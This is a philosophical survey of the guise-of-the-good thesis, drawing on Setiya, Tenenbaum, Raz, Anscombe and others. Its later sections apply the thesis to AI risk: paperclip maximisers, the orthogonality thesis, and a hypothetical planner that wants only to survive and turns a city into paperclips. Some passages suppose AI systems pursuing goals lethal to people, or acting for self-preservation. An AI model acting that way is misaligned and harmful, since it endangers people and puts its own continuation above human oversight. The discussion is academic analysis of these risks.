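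Kirwin points out that Setiya is borrowing John McDowell's idea that a consideration that normally counts for something can count for nothing in certain circumstances. Most of us would instead say that the danger to the man's own life is a good reason to flee, but that his family's danger is a much better reason to stay. The example may therefore seem badly chosen, but the argument requires only that the man himself accept McDowell's idea.

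Setiya's other example, which doesn't depend on McDowell, is a man who is giving up smoking at midnight and decides to smoke an entire pack this evening because he won't be able to tomorrow. He knows that he won't enjoy it and that the deadline does nothing to justify it. Kirwin compares this to finishing the last few mouthfuls of a rich dessert that no longer tastes good.

A defender could redescribe either man, perhaps by saying that the smoker wants to mark the end of an era. Setiya thinks that trading counterexamples and redescriptions has produced only a stalemate, so he rests his case on the five steps rather than the examples. Wright (2020), in *No Sympathy for the Devil*, calls the five-step argument the most serious challenge to the thesis because a defender can't answer it by reinterpreting a particular case.

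Setiya also considers a weaker version of the thesis. On this version, the agent need not think that his reason is good, because just having a reason in mind is a way of coming close to being rational. Setiya considers three kinds of rationality this could be, namely taking the means to one's ends, having attitudes that fit together, and having a virtuous disposition, and he rejects all three. Even if the first had succeeded, it would not have helped the thesis much, since a person can take effective means to an end without seeing any good in it.

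### Does thinking a reason good make an action intelligible?

Defenders of the thesis often say that we can't make sense of an action unless the agent saw some good in it. Setiya replies with the example of a woman who drinks coffee because she loves Sophocles. We are baffled, and it doesn't help to be told that she thinks her love of Sophocles is a good reason to drink coffee.

Kirwin agrees that the assurance doesn't help us, but thinks it would be different for the woman herself. Suppose the winner of a coffee-drinking contest gets to choose which ancient tragedian the university will honour with a marble statue. The woman can now explain why her love of Sophocles is a reason to drink coffee, and her action makes perfect sense to her. But it also makes sense to us, because the contest connects the coffee to something she wants. It is hard to tell from this example whether her action makes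 sense to her because she sees some good in it or because she sees how the coffee will get her the statue.

The coffee drinker also shows how much Setiya's theory allows. As Kirwin reads him, nothing in the nature of acting for a reason limits what someone's explanatory reason can be, although human psychology may make some reasons very unlikely. Kirwin objects that a reason must have some prior connection with an action to explain it, and suspects that we can understand this connection only in terms of what justifies what. If so, explanatory reasons would depend on justifying reasons. Kirwin raises this objection in a note but doesn't develop it.

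### The reply from Moore's paradox

In his handbook chapter, *The Guise of the Good*, Tenenbaum objects that Setiya may be wrongly inferring how an agent can see himself from how other people see him. Everyone accepts that people act for bad reasons, and that an observer can know that someone's reason is bad. But it doesn't follow that I can choose to act for a reason that I see is bad.

Tenenbaum compares this to Moore's paradox. It would be absurd for me to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it", although both halves could be true and someone else could say the same about me without oddity. Similarly, other people can see that I have made a judgement on poor evidence, but it is far from clear that I can, at least under normal circumstances, make a judgement on evidence I myself consider inadequate.

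Kirwin makes the same point by constructing a bad argument. People can believe things that are false, and I am a person, so I can believe something while acknowledging that it is false. The conclusion doesn't follow. Similarly, the fact that other people act for worthless reasons doesn't show that I can act for a reason I think worthless.

Kirwin doesn't think that Setiya makes this mistake. Setiya's argument is about what a belief such as "I am running because the house is on fire" commits us to. This belief doesn't imply that the fire justifies my running, and Setiya says of it, "That it is cast in the first person cannot alter its logical powers."

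But the comparison with belief is a problem even for this version. Suppose I think a shop is shut because it is Sunday. My thinking this doesn't imply that its being Sunday is good evidence, since shops here may well open on Sundays. By Setiya's reasoning, I should be able to think the shop is shut on the ground that it is Sunday while being convinced that the day has nothing to do with it. In ordinary circumstances I can't. So an agent may be unable to regard his own ground as worthless even if doing so involves no contradiction, and step 5 doesn't follow from step 4 without a further reason to think action differs from belief.

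### Is action like belief in this respect?

Tenenbaum's comparison weakens Setiya's argument, but it doesn't by itself support the guise-of-the-good thesis. I can't believe that the shop is shut because it's Sunday while thinking that the day is irrelevant, since in forming the belief I am trying to settle whether the shop is shut, and I can't settle this by appeal to something I think has no bearing on it. This explanation applies to action only if, in deciding what to do, I am trying to settle what would be good, or at least what my reasons support. Defenders of the thesis claim this and Setiya denies it. Tenenbaum can therefore use the comparison to show that Setiya hasn't proved his conclusion, but using it to show that the conclusion is false would be circular.

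We can still compare how people talk about their beliefs and their actions. Suppose I say that I think the shop is shut because it's Sunday, but that Sunday has nothing to do with whether it's shut. You will ask what my real grounds are. The thought of Sunday may have caused my belief, but it can't be my ground once I disown it. The smoker, by contrast, can say that he is finishing the pack because he has to stop at midnight, and that this is no reason to finish it. Many of us would recognise ourselves in this remark. The deadline also remains his reason, which shows in how he watches the clock and smokes faster as midnight approaches. On this evidence, it seems easier to act for a reason one thinks worthless than to believe something on grounds one thinks worthless.

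A defender could point out that people hold some beliefs they consider baseless. A nervous passenger may be convinced that the plane will crash while admitting that the engine noise that convinces her is no evidence of anything. Tenenbaum's qualification about normal circumstances allows for cases like hers. If the smoker is like this passenger, he could exist, but something has gone wrong with him.

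Wright tries to avoid the comparison with belief by looking at how we deliberate before we act. Suppose I switch on a lamp because my eyes feel strained. I probably don't deliberate first, but I might if I were afraid of finding a spider behind the lampshade. I would then count the strain on my eyes as relevant, but not the temperature in Nome, Alaska. Wright argues that whenever we act on a consideration, we would have counted it as relevant if we had deliberated first. To count as relevant, a consideration must weigh for or against something we might do. We would therefore have taken the reasons we act on to bear on whether to act.

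This is plausible for the lamp, but less so for the smoker. He could deliberate at nine o'clock, conclude that the deadline gives him no reason to smoke, and then start smoking at ten because of the deadline. Wright says that a rational person who understood his reasons would have to see that the one he acted on was relevant. But the thesis is supposed to cover anyone who acts on purpose, including irrational people. Wright's conclusion also leaves open whether the agent would have counted his reason for or against the action, so the guise of the good doesn't follow without a further step.

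### Kirwin's compromise

Kirwin thinks the two men see no good in what they do, and so agrees with Setiya that such actions are possible, but denies that they are ordinary intentional actions. If the man doesn't see the fire as a reason to flee, we will want to ask him again why he is fleeing. He can't say fear overcame him, because he would be denying that he was in control. He can't say he ran without thinking, because he would have to explain why he is still running. He can only repeat that the house is on fire, as if he were reporting on somebody else.

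Kirwin concludes that the man is alienated from his own action, and that the action is defective *as* an intentional action. Setiya could accept that something is wrong with the action but blame the man's character, since Setiya thinks we judge actions by ethical standards that do not come from the nature of agency. Kirwin replies that the man lacks the full sense of doing the thing himself, and that this sense is central to agency.

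On this view, the guise of the good describes what intentional action is like when nothing has gone wrong, just as "birds lay eggs" describes birds although many never lay any. This protects the thesis from Setiya's examples but makes it much less useful for ruling out particular goals. Kirwin allows that an alienated agent may be able to stop at any moment, and may plan carefully and carry out the plan with skill. Such an agent could competently pursue an end in which he saw nothing good.

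## Cases of wanting what is bad

Setiya thought that trading examples and redescriptions had produced a stalemate, so he argued instead from what a reason is. His argument leaves open whether anyone ever wants or does something without seeing good in it, so the examples still matter. The most famous early one comes from the theologian Augustine of Hippo, who wrote his *Confessions* around 400.

### The stolen pears

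One night in his sixteenth year, Augustine and some friends stripped a neighbour's pear tree. The pears looked and tasted poor, and he had better ones at home. The boys ate barely any and threw the rest to the pigs. Schmid's *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear Theft* contrasts Augustine with Eve, who ate the forbidden fruit because she thought it would make her wise. Augustine looked for anything that had attracted him to the theft and found "no temptation to ill, but the ill itself".

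Augustine held that we don't accept an explanation of a crime until we learn what the criminal hoped to gain or feared to lose. A man may kill for money or revenge, but Augustine found it hard to believe that anyone would kill simply for the sake of killing. He spent most of Book 2 of the *Confessions* trying to explain why he had stolen some pears as a teenager.

In *On Evil*, Aquinas interprets Augustine's theft as a way of getting what he mainly wanted, which was to act like his friends, to have a new experience or to break a rule. Augustine's reflections support this. He wonders whether he was imitating God's freedom by doing forbidden things with impunity, and he says he was ashamed of not being as shameless as the others.

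Schmid, following Robert O'Connell, thinks these two motives clash, because a boy out to prove that he answers to nobody shouldn't care what his gang thinks. Scott MacDonald replies that neither motive was strong enough alone, and Gareth Matthews suggests that the friends merely weakened each other's inhibitions. Schmid objects that MacDonald and Matthews both treat the theft as something each boy did for himself, while Augustine keeps insisting that he would never have done it alone.

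Schmid therefore separates each boy's reason for joining in from the group's reason for doing what it did. He imagines bored boys who all want to do something forbidden together. One climbs a fence, another stumbles over a ladder, and somebody points at the tree. Each sees some good in taking part, but nobody chose to steal bad pears and feed them to pigs. His darker case is the "Subverters", students Augustine later knew in Carthage, who humiliated strangers for no gain. Schmid suggests that such a gang breaks other people's standards to show that it sets its own.

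The clash may be less serious than Schmid thinks, since teenagers often defy adults to impress each other. Even on his account, every boy sees something good in taking part. The guise-of-the-good thesis is about what each agent sees in his own action, so the theft of the pears doesn't refute it. The case does suggest that a group can do something that none of its members sees any good in.

### Satan and the love of evil

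Augustine's boys only appeared to want evil for its own sake, but Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost* says he really wants it, crying "Evil be thou my Good" after his defeat. Anscombe replied that we can still ask what is good about a thing's being bad, and that Satan can answer that choosing evil keeps his will free and unsubmissive.

In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman applies the phrase "a rather sappy Satan" to a Satan who rejects the good only because he finds it slavish and inglorious. This Satan is really pursuing liberty and glory, and evil is just his means. Velleman holds that a Satan who came to think his aims really good would be "just another well-intentioned fool". Velleman's true Satan wants what he rightly believes to be unworthy of approval.

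This objection seems to assume that nobody who pursues some good can be thoroughly wicked. Anscombe's Nazi thinks it befits him to spend his last hour killing children, and he is not sappy. A Satan who would ruin mankind to keep his own will free is also wicked enough. Velleman does show, however, that Anscombe offers only one way to understand Satan and does not rule out a Satan who wants evil just because it is evil.

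In his handbook chapter, *The Guise of the Good*, Tenenbaum asks why a Satan attracted to badness as such isn't drawn to foul food, badly played music or boring activities. These are bad too, so they should attract him at least a little. This objection isn't decisive, because a taste for the bad might be as selective as a taste for the good. But Satan wants the evils that offend God, and foul food doesn't offend God. It seems more likely that he wants to defy God than that he wants whatever is bad.

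In *The Guise of the Bad* (2016), Raz distinguishes two meanings of "acting under the guise of the bad". A person may act because of features that in fact make the action bad, or he may take its badness to be a *reason* for doing it, which the thesis seems to rule out. Raz thinks that a person who claims to have such a reason usually has a different one. He may enjoy harming his victim, or want to shock people who think the act bad.

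Raz's hard case is the Luciferian, who understands the thesis and wants to defy it. The Luciferian wants to make badness a reason by choosing it as one, much as somebody might want to add one to one and not get two. Raz thinks we can understand this ambition, although nobody could achieve it. One could follow Anscombe and say that the Luciferian sees some good in defiance. But he may be trying to act for a reason while seeing nothing good in his action, and then he would fail without noticing.

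Raz considers two accounts of what happens when the Luciferian acts. On the first, the Luciferian really does come to believe, irrationally, that the badness of the act is a reason for it, and the thesis needs an exception. On the second, he acts from an urge to defy, and the belief only hides this from him. Raz compares him to a man who wants revenge for an accidental injury and persuades himself that the other person hurt him deliberately. The man thinks he is acting on that belief, but he is acting from a wish for revenge. If the Luciferian is like this, the thesis needs no exception, because he isn't acting for the reason he claims to have.

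Raz doesn't settle which account is right. He thinks the Luciferian's own perspective, in which he is acting for the bad, matters more because it affects what he does. Whichever account we accept, the Luciferian does the bad thing on purpose, and saving the thesis only changes how we describe his belief.

Tenenbaum (2018), in *The Guise of the Guise of the Bad*, argues that such cases cause serious trouble only for the content version of the thesis, which implies that Satan must believe there is something good in evil. On the attitude version, Satan can know that evil is bad and still treat it as good in pursuing it. Tenenbaum compares this to akrasia and perversity in belief, as when a person clings to a conspiracy theory partly because all the experts reject it.

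The analogy between Satan and a conspiracy theorist may only partly help. The conspiracy theorist defies the evidence but still thinks his theory is true, and nobody seems to believe something because it is false. So the analogy allows for a Satan who wants what he has every reason to reject, but less obviously for one who wants evil because it is evil.

### Despair and ill will

In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), Michael Stocker complained that most philosophers assumed that "the good and only the good attracts". This combines two claims, that the good always attracts and that only the good does. Someone who is tired or depressed may agree that it would be good to see his friends and feel no wish to see them, which shows that the first claim is false. The guise-of-the-good thesis requires only the second, so to refute it Stocker needs examples of people who are attracted by something in which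 they see no good at all.

According to Velleman, Stocker holds that we often want things we consider worthless or bad, and want them as such. Velleman attributes these desires to our moods. He says that a playful mood includes wanting to do things that have no particular value, and a self-destructive mood includes wanting what will harm us.

Velleman then describes himself in despair after a great disappointment. He refuses invitations, keeps the shades drawn and smashes some crockery. He isn't trying to feel better, and he says that anyone who smashed crockery to feel better "didn't feel all that bad to begin with". He smashes it because doing so is worthless. If it seemed good, even just for someone in despair, he would make a point of not doing it.

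Han-Pile (2025), in *Guises of Despair*, describes another kind of despair, in which a person still desires some good but believes that she can't obtain it, and the conflict leaves her unable to act. But Velleman's example doesn't need to be typical, because the thesis is supposed to be a necessary truth, which a single possible exception would refute.

A defender does better to question what Velleman means when he says that smashing things "makes sense" in light of despair. Anscombe accepted "It befits a Nazi" as a final answer, so she could presumably accept "It befits someone in despair". Tenenbaum also allows that one could state a similar thesis in terms of what is fitting instead of good. Velleman would answer that the despairing agent would refuse to do the act if it appealed to him as something good. But he agrees that the agent has a reason that recommends the act to him, and denies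 only that it does so by presenting the act as good. His example is therefore a problem for anyone who insists on the word "good", but much less of one for Gregory, who requires only that the agent believe he has a justifying reason.

Ill will is easier to explain. A man who hates a colleague may want him to fail, even if the man himself would gain nothing. The failure would be bad for the colleague, but the man may think it deserved or look forward to it. Raz's remark about people who enjoy harming others applies to him. Someone who is ashamed of his hatred and sees no good in the harm he wishes on another person is harder to explain. If he only wishes it, Tenenbaum can say, as he does of the losing squash player, that the harm still *looks* good to him. If he acts on the wish, he does something he thinks he shouldn't, which is how weakness of will is usually described.

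### Weakness of will

Tenenbaum gives the example of a student who watches a whole season of her favourite series instead of studying for an exam, although she believes this is the worse option. This is akrasia, intentionally doing what one judges to be worse than an available alternative. It doesn't refute a thesis that requires an agent to see only some good in what she does, since the student presumably expects to enjoy the series. Raz describes actions of this kind as done for a reason the agent believes is outweighed, and adds that the reason doesn't fully explain the action. The fun of the series explains why the student wanted to watch it, but not why she did so when she thought she had a better reason to study. That needs another explanation, perhaps that she was tired or anxious about the exam.

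The student's case does refute a stronger thesis, that anyone who acts intentionally judges the action to be best. Davidson came close to this view, because he took an intention to be an unconditional judgement in favour of the action. On such a view, if the student intends to watch the series, she must judge that watching it is best. But she also judges that studying is best, so she seems to contradict herself.

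Davidson avoids the contradiction using the distinction Tenenbaum borrowed for the squash player. The student judges that, *given everything relevant*, it is best to study. When she starts the next episode, she judges unconditionally that it is best to watch. These judgements are consistent, just as "given the forecast, it will probably rain" is consistent with "it will stay dry". She is still irrational, because her unconditional judgement should reflect everything she considers relevant. Tenenbaum welcomes this result, since akrasia is irrational.

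Michael Bratman, David Pears and Christine Tappolet object that weak-willed people often act against their unconditional judgement too. The student might pause between episodes, say flatly that it would be better to study, and press play. To save his account, Davidson would have to say that she has secretly judged the opposite, but the only evidence for that judgement is that she goes on watching, which is what the judgement was supposed to explain. John McDowell raises a related doubt. The series may well come out better if she compares her options as a fan, but he denies that she needs to have made any comparison in its favour that is independent of a particular point of view.

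Tenenbaum replies that the student need only judge that watching the series is good, not that it is better than studying. She has discounted the appeal of the series but acts on it anyway, much as a juror might decide that a witness is unreliable and still believe him. On the attitude version, she can do this while still believing that studying would be best.

This is a reasonable account of the student, who could tell us what she likes about the series. It is less convincing about Watson's squash player, if he does hit his opponent in the face and sincerely says he saw nothing good in it. To explain that case, Raz needs his exception for people who have partly lost control. He discusses a real example, the killer Perry Smith, whom Truman Capote interviewed for *In Cold Blood*. Smith said he thought his victim was a very nice gentleman until the moment he cut his throat, and didn't realise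 what he had done until he heard the sound. Raz suggests that this may be a marginal case of intentional action, and he thinks any psychological thesis has marginal cases.

This seems right about Smith, who by his own account hardly knew what he was doing. It would be harder to say of a squash player who waited for his opponent to turn round and took careful aim. A defender of the thesis would have to insist that this player saw some good in the blow, even if he sincerely denied it. Weakness of will therefore refutes the claim that we always do what we judge best, at least if judging something best means believing that it is. The more modest thesis survives, but its defenders have to reject some agents' sincere reports about themselves.

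### Acts that express emotion

In *Arational Actions* (1991), Rosalind Hursthouse described things people do in the grip of an emotion. *Voodoo Dolls and Angry Lions* lists some of her examples, including rumpling someone's hair out of love, gouging holes in a picture out of hatred, and rolling around in one's dead wife's clothes out of grief. In *Explaining Emotional Outbursts*, Bloom gives Hursthouse's three conditions for such actions: the agent acts intentionally, doesn't act for a reason, and wouldn't have acted if he had not been in the grip of the emotion.

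Hursthouse uses her examples to argue against the theory, associated with Davidson, that a desire and a suitable belief explain every intentional action. To explain in this way why a woman tears up a photograph of her enemy, we would have to attribute an absurd belief to her, such as that the photograph *is* her enemy. Hursthouse concludes that the woman's desire explains what she does without any such belief.

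The guise-of-the-good thesis faces a similar difficulty, because the woman may see nothing good in a torn photograph. Tenenbaum answers that she may still see something good in tearing it. This is plausible, since people often value doing a thing, such as dancing, more than its result. Some philosophers add that people do such things for their own sake, as a way of doing justice to how serious or joyful a situation is. The widower doesn't expect to achieve anything by lying among his wife's clothes, but being close to them may well seem good to him.

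The woman's emotion gives us some evidence that tearing the photograph seemed good to her, independent of the fact that she tore it. If we know what a person feels, we can often predict which actions will appeal to him. Angry people kick doors and don't usually rumple anyone's hair, and someone who feels ashamed hides his face even in the dark. Without this evidence, one could object that we have only the act to go on, a complaint similar to Gregory's about inferring what people value from what they want.

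Hursthouse could reply that an action can appeal to someone who sees nothing good in it. She would be right if seeing good in an action meant having a belief about its value, because the woman with the photograph probably has no such belief. Her examples therefore count against the content version more than the attitude version. Raz, who holds the content version, treats some acts of this kind as exceptions in which the agent has partly lost control. That fits a furious kick but not calmly rumpling a child's hair. Raz would do better to say that rumpling the child's hair is an idle action, which his thesis doesn't cover, or that affection is an obvious good.

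### How much of the thesis is left

According to a review of Tenenbaum's *Appearances of the Good*, the doctrine "survives for the most part in attenuated forms", and the examples show why. Defenders can claim only that an agent sees some good in what he does, not that he thinks it best. They also have to allow that the good may lie in the act itself, and that the agent may be unable to say what it is. Raz concedes that his broad sense of "good" isn't the ordinary English one.

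Defenders who follow Raz also need exceptions for people barely in control of themselves, and perhaps for the Luciferian. Those who follow Tenenbaum need fewer exceptions, but they have to say that an agent can take something to be good while believing it isn't.

Raz also limits which agents the thesis covers. He had already set aside animals without concepts, and in 2016 he explains that the thesis follows from powers human beings can have, not from the nature of intention or choice. These powers let people recognise value, and people use them automatically once they have them. This is a large concession from a leading defender, because it means a creature could have intentions without falling under the thesis.

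The weakened thesis would still be empty if its defenders could answer every counterexample by finding some hidden good or by saying that the agent wasn't in control. But we can test both answers. If Augustine stole the pears for his friends' company, we would expect him to lose interest when they went home. If rage took away the squash player's control, we would not expect him to stop and think about whether the referee was looking.

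The thesis would fail if somebody pursued an aim carefully over a long time, weighed it against other things, and still saw nothing in its favour. The Luciferian is meant to be such a person, and Velleman's despairing man comes close, but neither is a clear example. A defender can say that the Luciferian values defiance, and the despairing man thinks that smashing crockery makes sense. The thesis implies that nobody with the powers Raz describes could pursue an aim in this way while in full control of himself, but it barely limits how bad an aim can be. Anscombe's Satan and her Nazi are both consistent with it, and so is a man who wants to ruin a colleague.

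## Whether any final goal is impossible to see as good

The exclusion argument works only if at least one final goal could not appear good to anyone in any respect. Anscombe's example of the Nazi suggests that a wicked goal can still appear good to someone. If the thesis excludes anything, it is more likely to exclude pointless goals, such as making paperclips for their own sake. Whether it does depends on how we read "good". On a formal reading, a goal appears good to an agent if the agent treats it as something to pursue. On Anscombe's stronger reading, the agent must see the goal as having a feature that really is one of the forms of good, such as health or friendship.

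### Scoring outcomes by how good they appear

Suppose an AI system runs a steelworks and can use its last load of steel to make paperclips or hospital beds, or leave it to rust. We score each outcome from 0 to 1 for how good it appears to the system. For a second system, we reverse these scores by subtracting each from 1.

| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 1 | 0 |
| Hospital beds | 0.4 | 0.6 |
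| Rust | 0 | 1 |

System A makes paperclips, and system B lets the steel rust. The scores also determine how the systems gamble. Suppose each must choose between making beds for certain and tossing a coin that gives paperclips on heads and rust on tails. The coin toss is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 to system A, which scores beds at 0.4, so A tosses the coin. The toss is also worth 0.5 to system B, but B scores beds at 0.6, so it makes beds. Each system takes the option that appears best to it, so the guise-of-the-good thesis holds for both.

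We could have put any numbers in the table. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* notes that agents that maximise expected utility, as the two systems do, can rank final outcomes in any order. It also treats every way of swapping scores between outcomes as equally likely. That assumption models our ignorance of an agent's goals. It is not evidence that engineers could build every such agent, but the formal thesis gives us no reason to rule any of them out.

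The scoring does exclude some agents. If a system prefers paperclips to beds, beds to rust, and rust to paperclips, no scores can represent its preferences, because paperclips would have to score both higher and lower than rust. But this rules out only the combination of preferences, so any of the three outcomes could still be some agent's favourite.

System A could pursue rust even though it scores rust at 0. The zero point is arbitrary, since A would make all the same choices if we added 1 to every score, so a score of 0 doesn't show that A sees no good in rust. If the only alternative to rust were an explosion that A scored lower, A would pursue rust as the lesser evil, which the thesis counts as a good.

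*Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work about giving AI systems the right goals, describes a paperclip maximiser in two ways. On the simpler description, "makes more paperclips" plays the role in the machine's reasoning that "better" plays in ours, as the formal reading requires. On what the article calls the deeper description, the machine only works out facts, such as how many paperclips each action would produce, and then takes an action with a high number. It has no opinion about what is better, so when it takes a person apart for raw material, it isn't disagreeing with us about the value of human life. A defender of the formal reading could reply that the machine still treats paperclips as something to pursue. But by that standard a chess program treats checkmate as good, and the thesis becomes too easy to satisfy to exclude any goal.

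### What a paperclip maximiser could answer

Anscombe requires an agent to be able to say what is desirable about its goal, not just to score it highly. Suppose we ask a paperclip maximiser why it is buying a steelworks, and it answers that it needs wire to make paperclips. If it wants paperclips because offices keep running out of them, we understand it, but then paperclips are not its final goal. A true maximiser just wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, and we would still ask what is desirable about that.

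The machine might explain its goal by mentioning some recognised good, such as order, completeness or craft. We can test these answers by asking what else it would do if they were true. If it wanted order, it would accept neat rows of steel rods in place of paperclips. If it wanted a complete collection, it could stop once it had a paperclip of every size and colour. If it cared about craft, it would rather make one excellent paperclip than a thousand crooked ones. A system that only wants as many paperclips as possible would do none of these things, so the answers make its goal intelligible only by replacing it with a different one.

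A more promising answer is that making paperclips is good because it is what the machine is for. Anscombe's Nazi similarly appealed to what befits him, and doing what befits one is plausibly a real form of good. A machine that engineers built to make as many paperclips as it could might say that doing so befits it, and this seems to match its behaviour. But if the engineers decided to convert it to making staples, a machine that cared about doing what it was for would switch to staples, whereas a true paperclip maximiser would keep trying to make paperclips. A machine that came to want paperclips through an accident in training could not give this answer.

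Suppose, then, that the machine says only "so that there will be more paperclips". What it wants is clear, as it is with the man who puts green books on his roof. On Anscombe's reading, it still hasn't told us what is desirable about paperclips. Anyone who uses this reading to rule out the goal has to say that the machine doesn't really want paperclips, however well it makes them.

Gosling gives a reason to doubt that any final goal is impossible to see as good. He contrasts a man who eats breakfast out of habit with one who has thought about it and gives breakfast priority for its own sake. Neither man can say what the good of breakfast is, but the question would scandalise the second. Gosling thinks the second man considers breakfast a good thing, because he uses it to decide whether there is any good in doing other things. A paperclip maximiser uses paperclips in the same way when it judges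 its plans by how many paperclips they would produce.

Gosling's other people, who simply accept life and knowledge as goals, think those goals good in this same weak sense. He recognises that health is good for people in another sense, whether they want it or not. If we accept the weak sense, we are back with the formal reading, so the exclusion argument needs the stronger one. It also needs an argument that nobody can have a final goal without seeing something good about it in that stronger sense. Anscombe's examples make this plausible for human beings, but they don't prove it even for them.

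We may also be mistaking our own list of goods for the only possible one. Bostrom borrows an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, about old science-fiction magazine covers that showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and never asked whether a giant insect would. Perhaps we make the same mistake when we see nothing to want in a heap of paperclips. Anscombe could reply that whether something is a form of good doesn't depend on who is attracted to it, but she would then have to explain what makes it a form of good. Aquinas's answer depended on what suits the nature of whoever wants it, and an artificial mind might have a very different nature from ours.

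Even if Anscombe's reading excludes brute goals, for which the agent can give no further point, it excludes fewer goals than Bostrom's examples suggest. Someone who counts the grains of sand on Boracay, or calculates pi forever, can say that he wants to know the answer, and knowledge is a form of good, even if this is an odd way to spend one's life.

### Disastrous goals that pass the test

A goal can be intelligible and still be disastrous for everyone else. An agent that wanted to know as many digits of pi as possible would have a reason to turn whole cities into computers. The people Gosling describes always put knowledge before life, so they would apparently have to carry out an experiment that required killing a thousand people.

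Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), points out that human goals vary enormously, citing, among others, saints, serial killers and the many people who used to enjoy torture and executions as public spectacles. He argues that if we can build human-level AI, we could give it any goal that even one human being has had, most directly by making a digital copy of that person's mind. On Anscombe's reading, these goals should pass her test, at least where people pursued them for reasons, because those people must have seen some real form of good in them.

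Armstrong also describes an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate the plans of one other agent, even after that agent dies. He thinks vengeful people already come close to this. If we asked such an agent why it was ruining a dead man's country, it could answer that the man would have hated it. Most of us would find this answer horrible, but we would understand it.

Indifference poses a further problem for the exclusion argument. Bostrom discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a hedonist who cares about all his future experiences except those on future Tuesdays. This hedonist prefers agony on a future Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but it passes Anscombe's test, because avoiding a mild pain is a recognisable good. Arbital quotes Hume's remark that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world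 to a scratch on one's finger. Someone with that preference also passes, because avoiding a scratch is a recognisable good.

Both people are strange because of what they ignore, and the guise-of-the-good thesis doesn't limit what an agent can ignore. Much of the danger in the paperclip story comes from the same kind of indifference. A machine that cared only about a cure for malaria, which everyone would recognise as a good, might still be lethal.

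### Bostrom's reasons for orthogonality

Only some of Bostrom's reasons for the orthogonality thesis help against Anscombe, whom he was not addressing. He begins with the space of possible minds, of which human minds occupy a small corner. An artificial mind need not care about food, survival or reputation for their own sake, as an evolved creature might. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with human values. This is a good reason not to expect machines to resemble us, but an impossible combination of mind and goal won't occur anywhere in that space, however large it is. The Arbital article considers a similar objection, that the same argument would show that some minds believe 2 + 2 = 5. It accepts that, to a sceptic, the number of possible minds would support only a very weak version of orthogonality.

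Bostrom then compares his thesis to Hume's theory of motivation, on which beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Hume's theory would answer a critic who thinks that an intelligent agent would arrive at beliefs about what is good and be moved by them. It doesn't answer Anscombe, since someone can hold that every action needs a desire and still think that there are limits on what anyone can desire.

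Bostrom does not want the orthogonality thesis to depend on Hume's theory of motivation. He says that even if beliefs can sometimes motivate by themselves, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or a very intelligent agent might never acquire such beliefs. These replies also fail against the stronger reading of the guise-of-the-good thesis. They explain how a desire for paperclips could prevail once an agent had it, but Anscombe asks whether anyone could have it.

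Bostrom's remarks about objective values are stronger. He argues that even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them to act on them, an agent could be excellent at planning and prediction and still lack whatever faculty it takes to understand those facts. This is compatible with Anscombe's reading, since an agent could pursue knowledge or glory without any grasp of why it shouldn't kill people for them. But it supports the possibility of wicked agents more than that of agents with pointless goals.

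Bostrom's last suggestion is that engineers might build a highly intelligent system, which he also calls an "optimization process", so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. The stronger reading doesn't rule this out, because it limits only what can be wanted, and such a system wants nothing. But it is then unclear whether the system has a final goal in the sense that Anscombe or Raz would recognise, which depends on whether it is an agent of the kind the thesis covers.

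### Armstrong's argument from what engineers could build

Armstrong defends a slightly narrower claim than Bostrom does. He argues that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any final goal, provided the goal isn't too complex for the agent to handle and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He wants to settle the question by looking at systems rather than theories of value.

Armstrong's simplest case is an agent built around a separate scoring function, like the table for the steelworks. Engineers could replace the function, and the planning would work as before. He says orthogonality is trivially true of such agents, but he admits that neural networks and human beings don't work this way.

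Armstrong also uses AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but computable versions approximate it. He says we can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, so that the agent receives a reward whenever the goal is met. But according to the Arbital article, designs like AIXI can have goals only about their sensory input, such as the reward signal, and it would not be easy to give one goals about objects in the world. If AIXI were rewarded for making paperclips, it would therefore make them for the reward, and not as a final goal.

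Armstrong mainly argues from what a critic of orthogonality would have to believe. If no efficient system could have some goal, then a human society trying to design one would have to fail, even with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive, such as a powerful being's threat to destroy everyone unless they succeed. He adds that a rich society that set out to achieve the goal itself would also have to fail, which he thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature.

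A defender of Anscombe's reading can accept much of this. People who made paperclips under threat would be doing it to stay alive, so their final goal would be survival. But Armstrong then imagines a machine with the threat built in. One part, which need not be intelligent, checks whether the number of paperclips is going up and punishes the other part if it isn't. The other part is an intelligent planner that wants only to go on existing. If we asked the planner why it was turning the city into paperclips, it would say "to survive", and we would have no further question. It would still turn the city into paperclips, even though everything it wanted fell under a real form of good.

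Armstrong adds that if the planner were anything like a human, it would soon make the imposed goal its own, as hostages sometimes come to side with their captors. Someone who thinks brute goals are impossible would have to say that the planner could work for paperclips all its life without ever wanting them for their own sake. It might instead come to see some good in them, as people do with jobs they first took for the money.

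Armstrong's conclusion also depends on his definition of a goal. In a footnote he adopts an informal definition, on which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. An agent that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has ice cream among its goals, whether or not ice cream appears good to it. So Armstrong gives strong reasons to think that engineers who could build advanced AI could build systems that steer towards almost anything measurable, but he doesn't show that these systems would want those things in Anscombe's sense. Her claim therefore survives, but it loses its relevance to AI risk. The Arbital article says that a definition of "intelligence" designed to exclude paperclip maximisers would not make them any less powerful, and the same is true of a definition of "want".

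### Charity as a limit on goals

Davidson's principle of charity offers another way to limit goals, without starting from a list of goods. It concerns how we could understand a stranger whose language nobody has translated. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this kind of project "radical interpretation" and traces it to work by Davidson and David Lewis in the 1970s. Davidson held that we can interpret the stranger only if we assume that he is mostly consistent, is mostly right about the world and mostly wants things worth wanting, all by our own standards.

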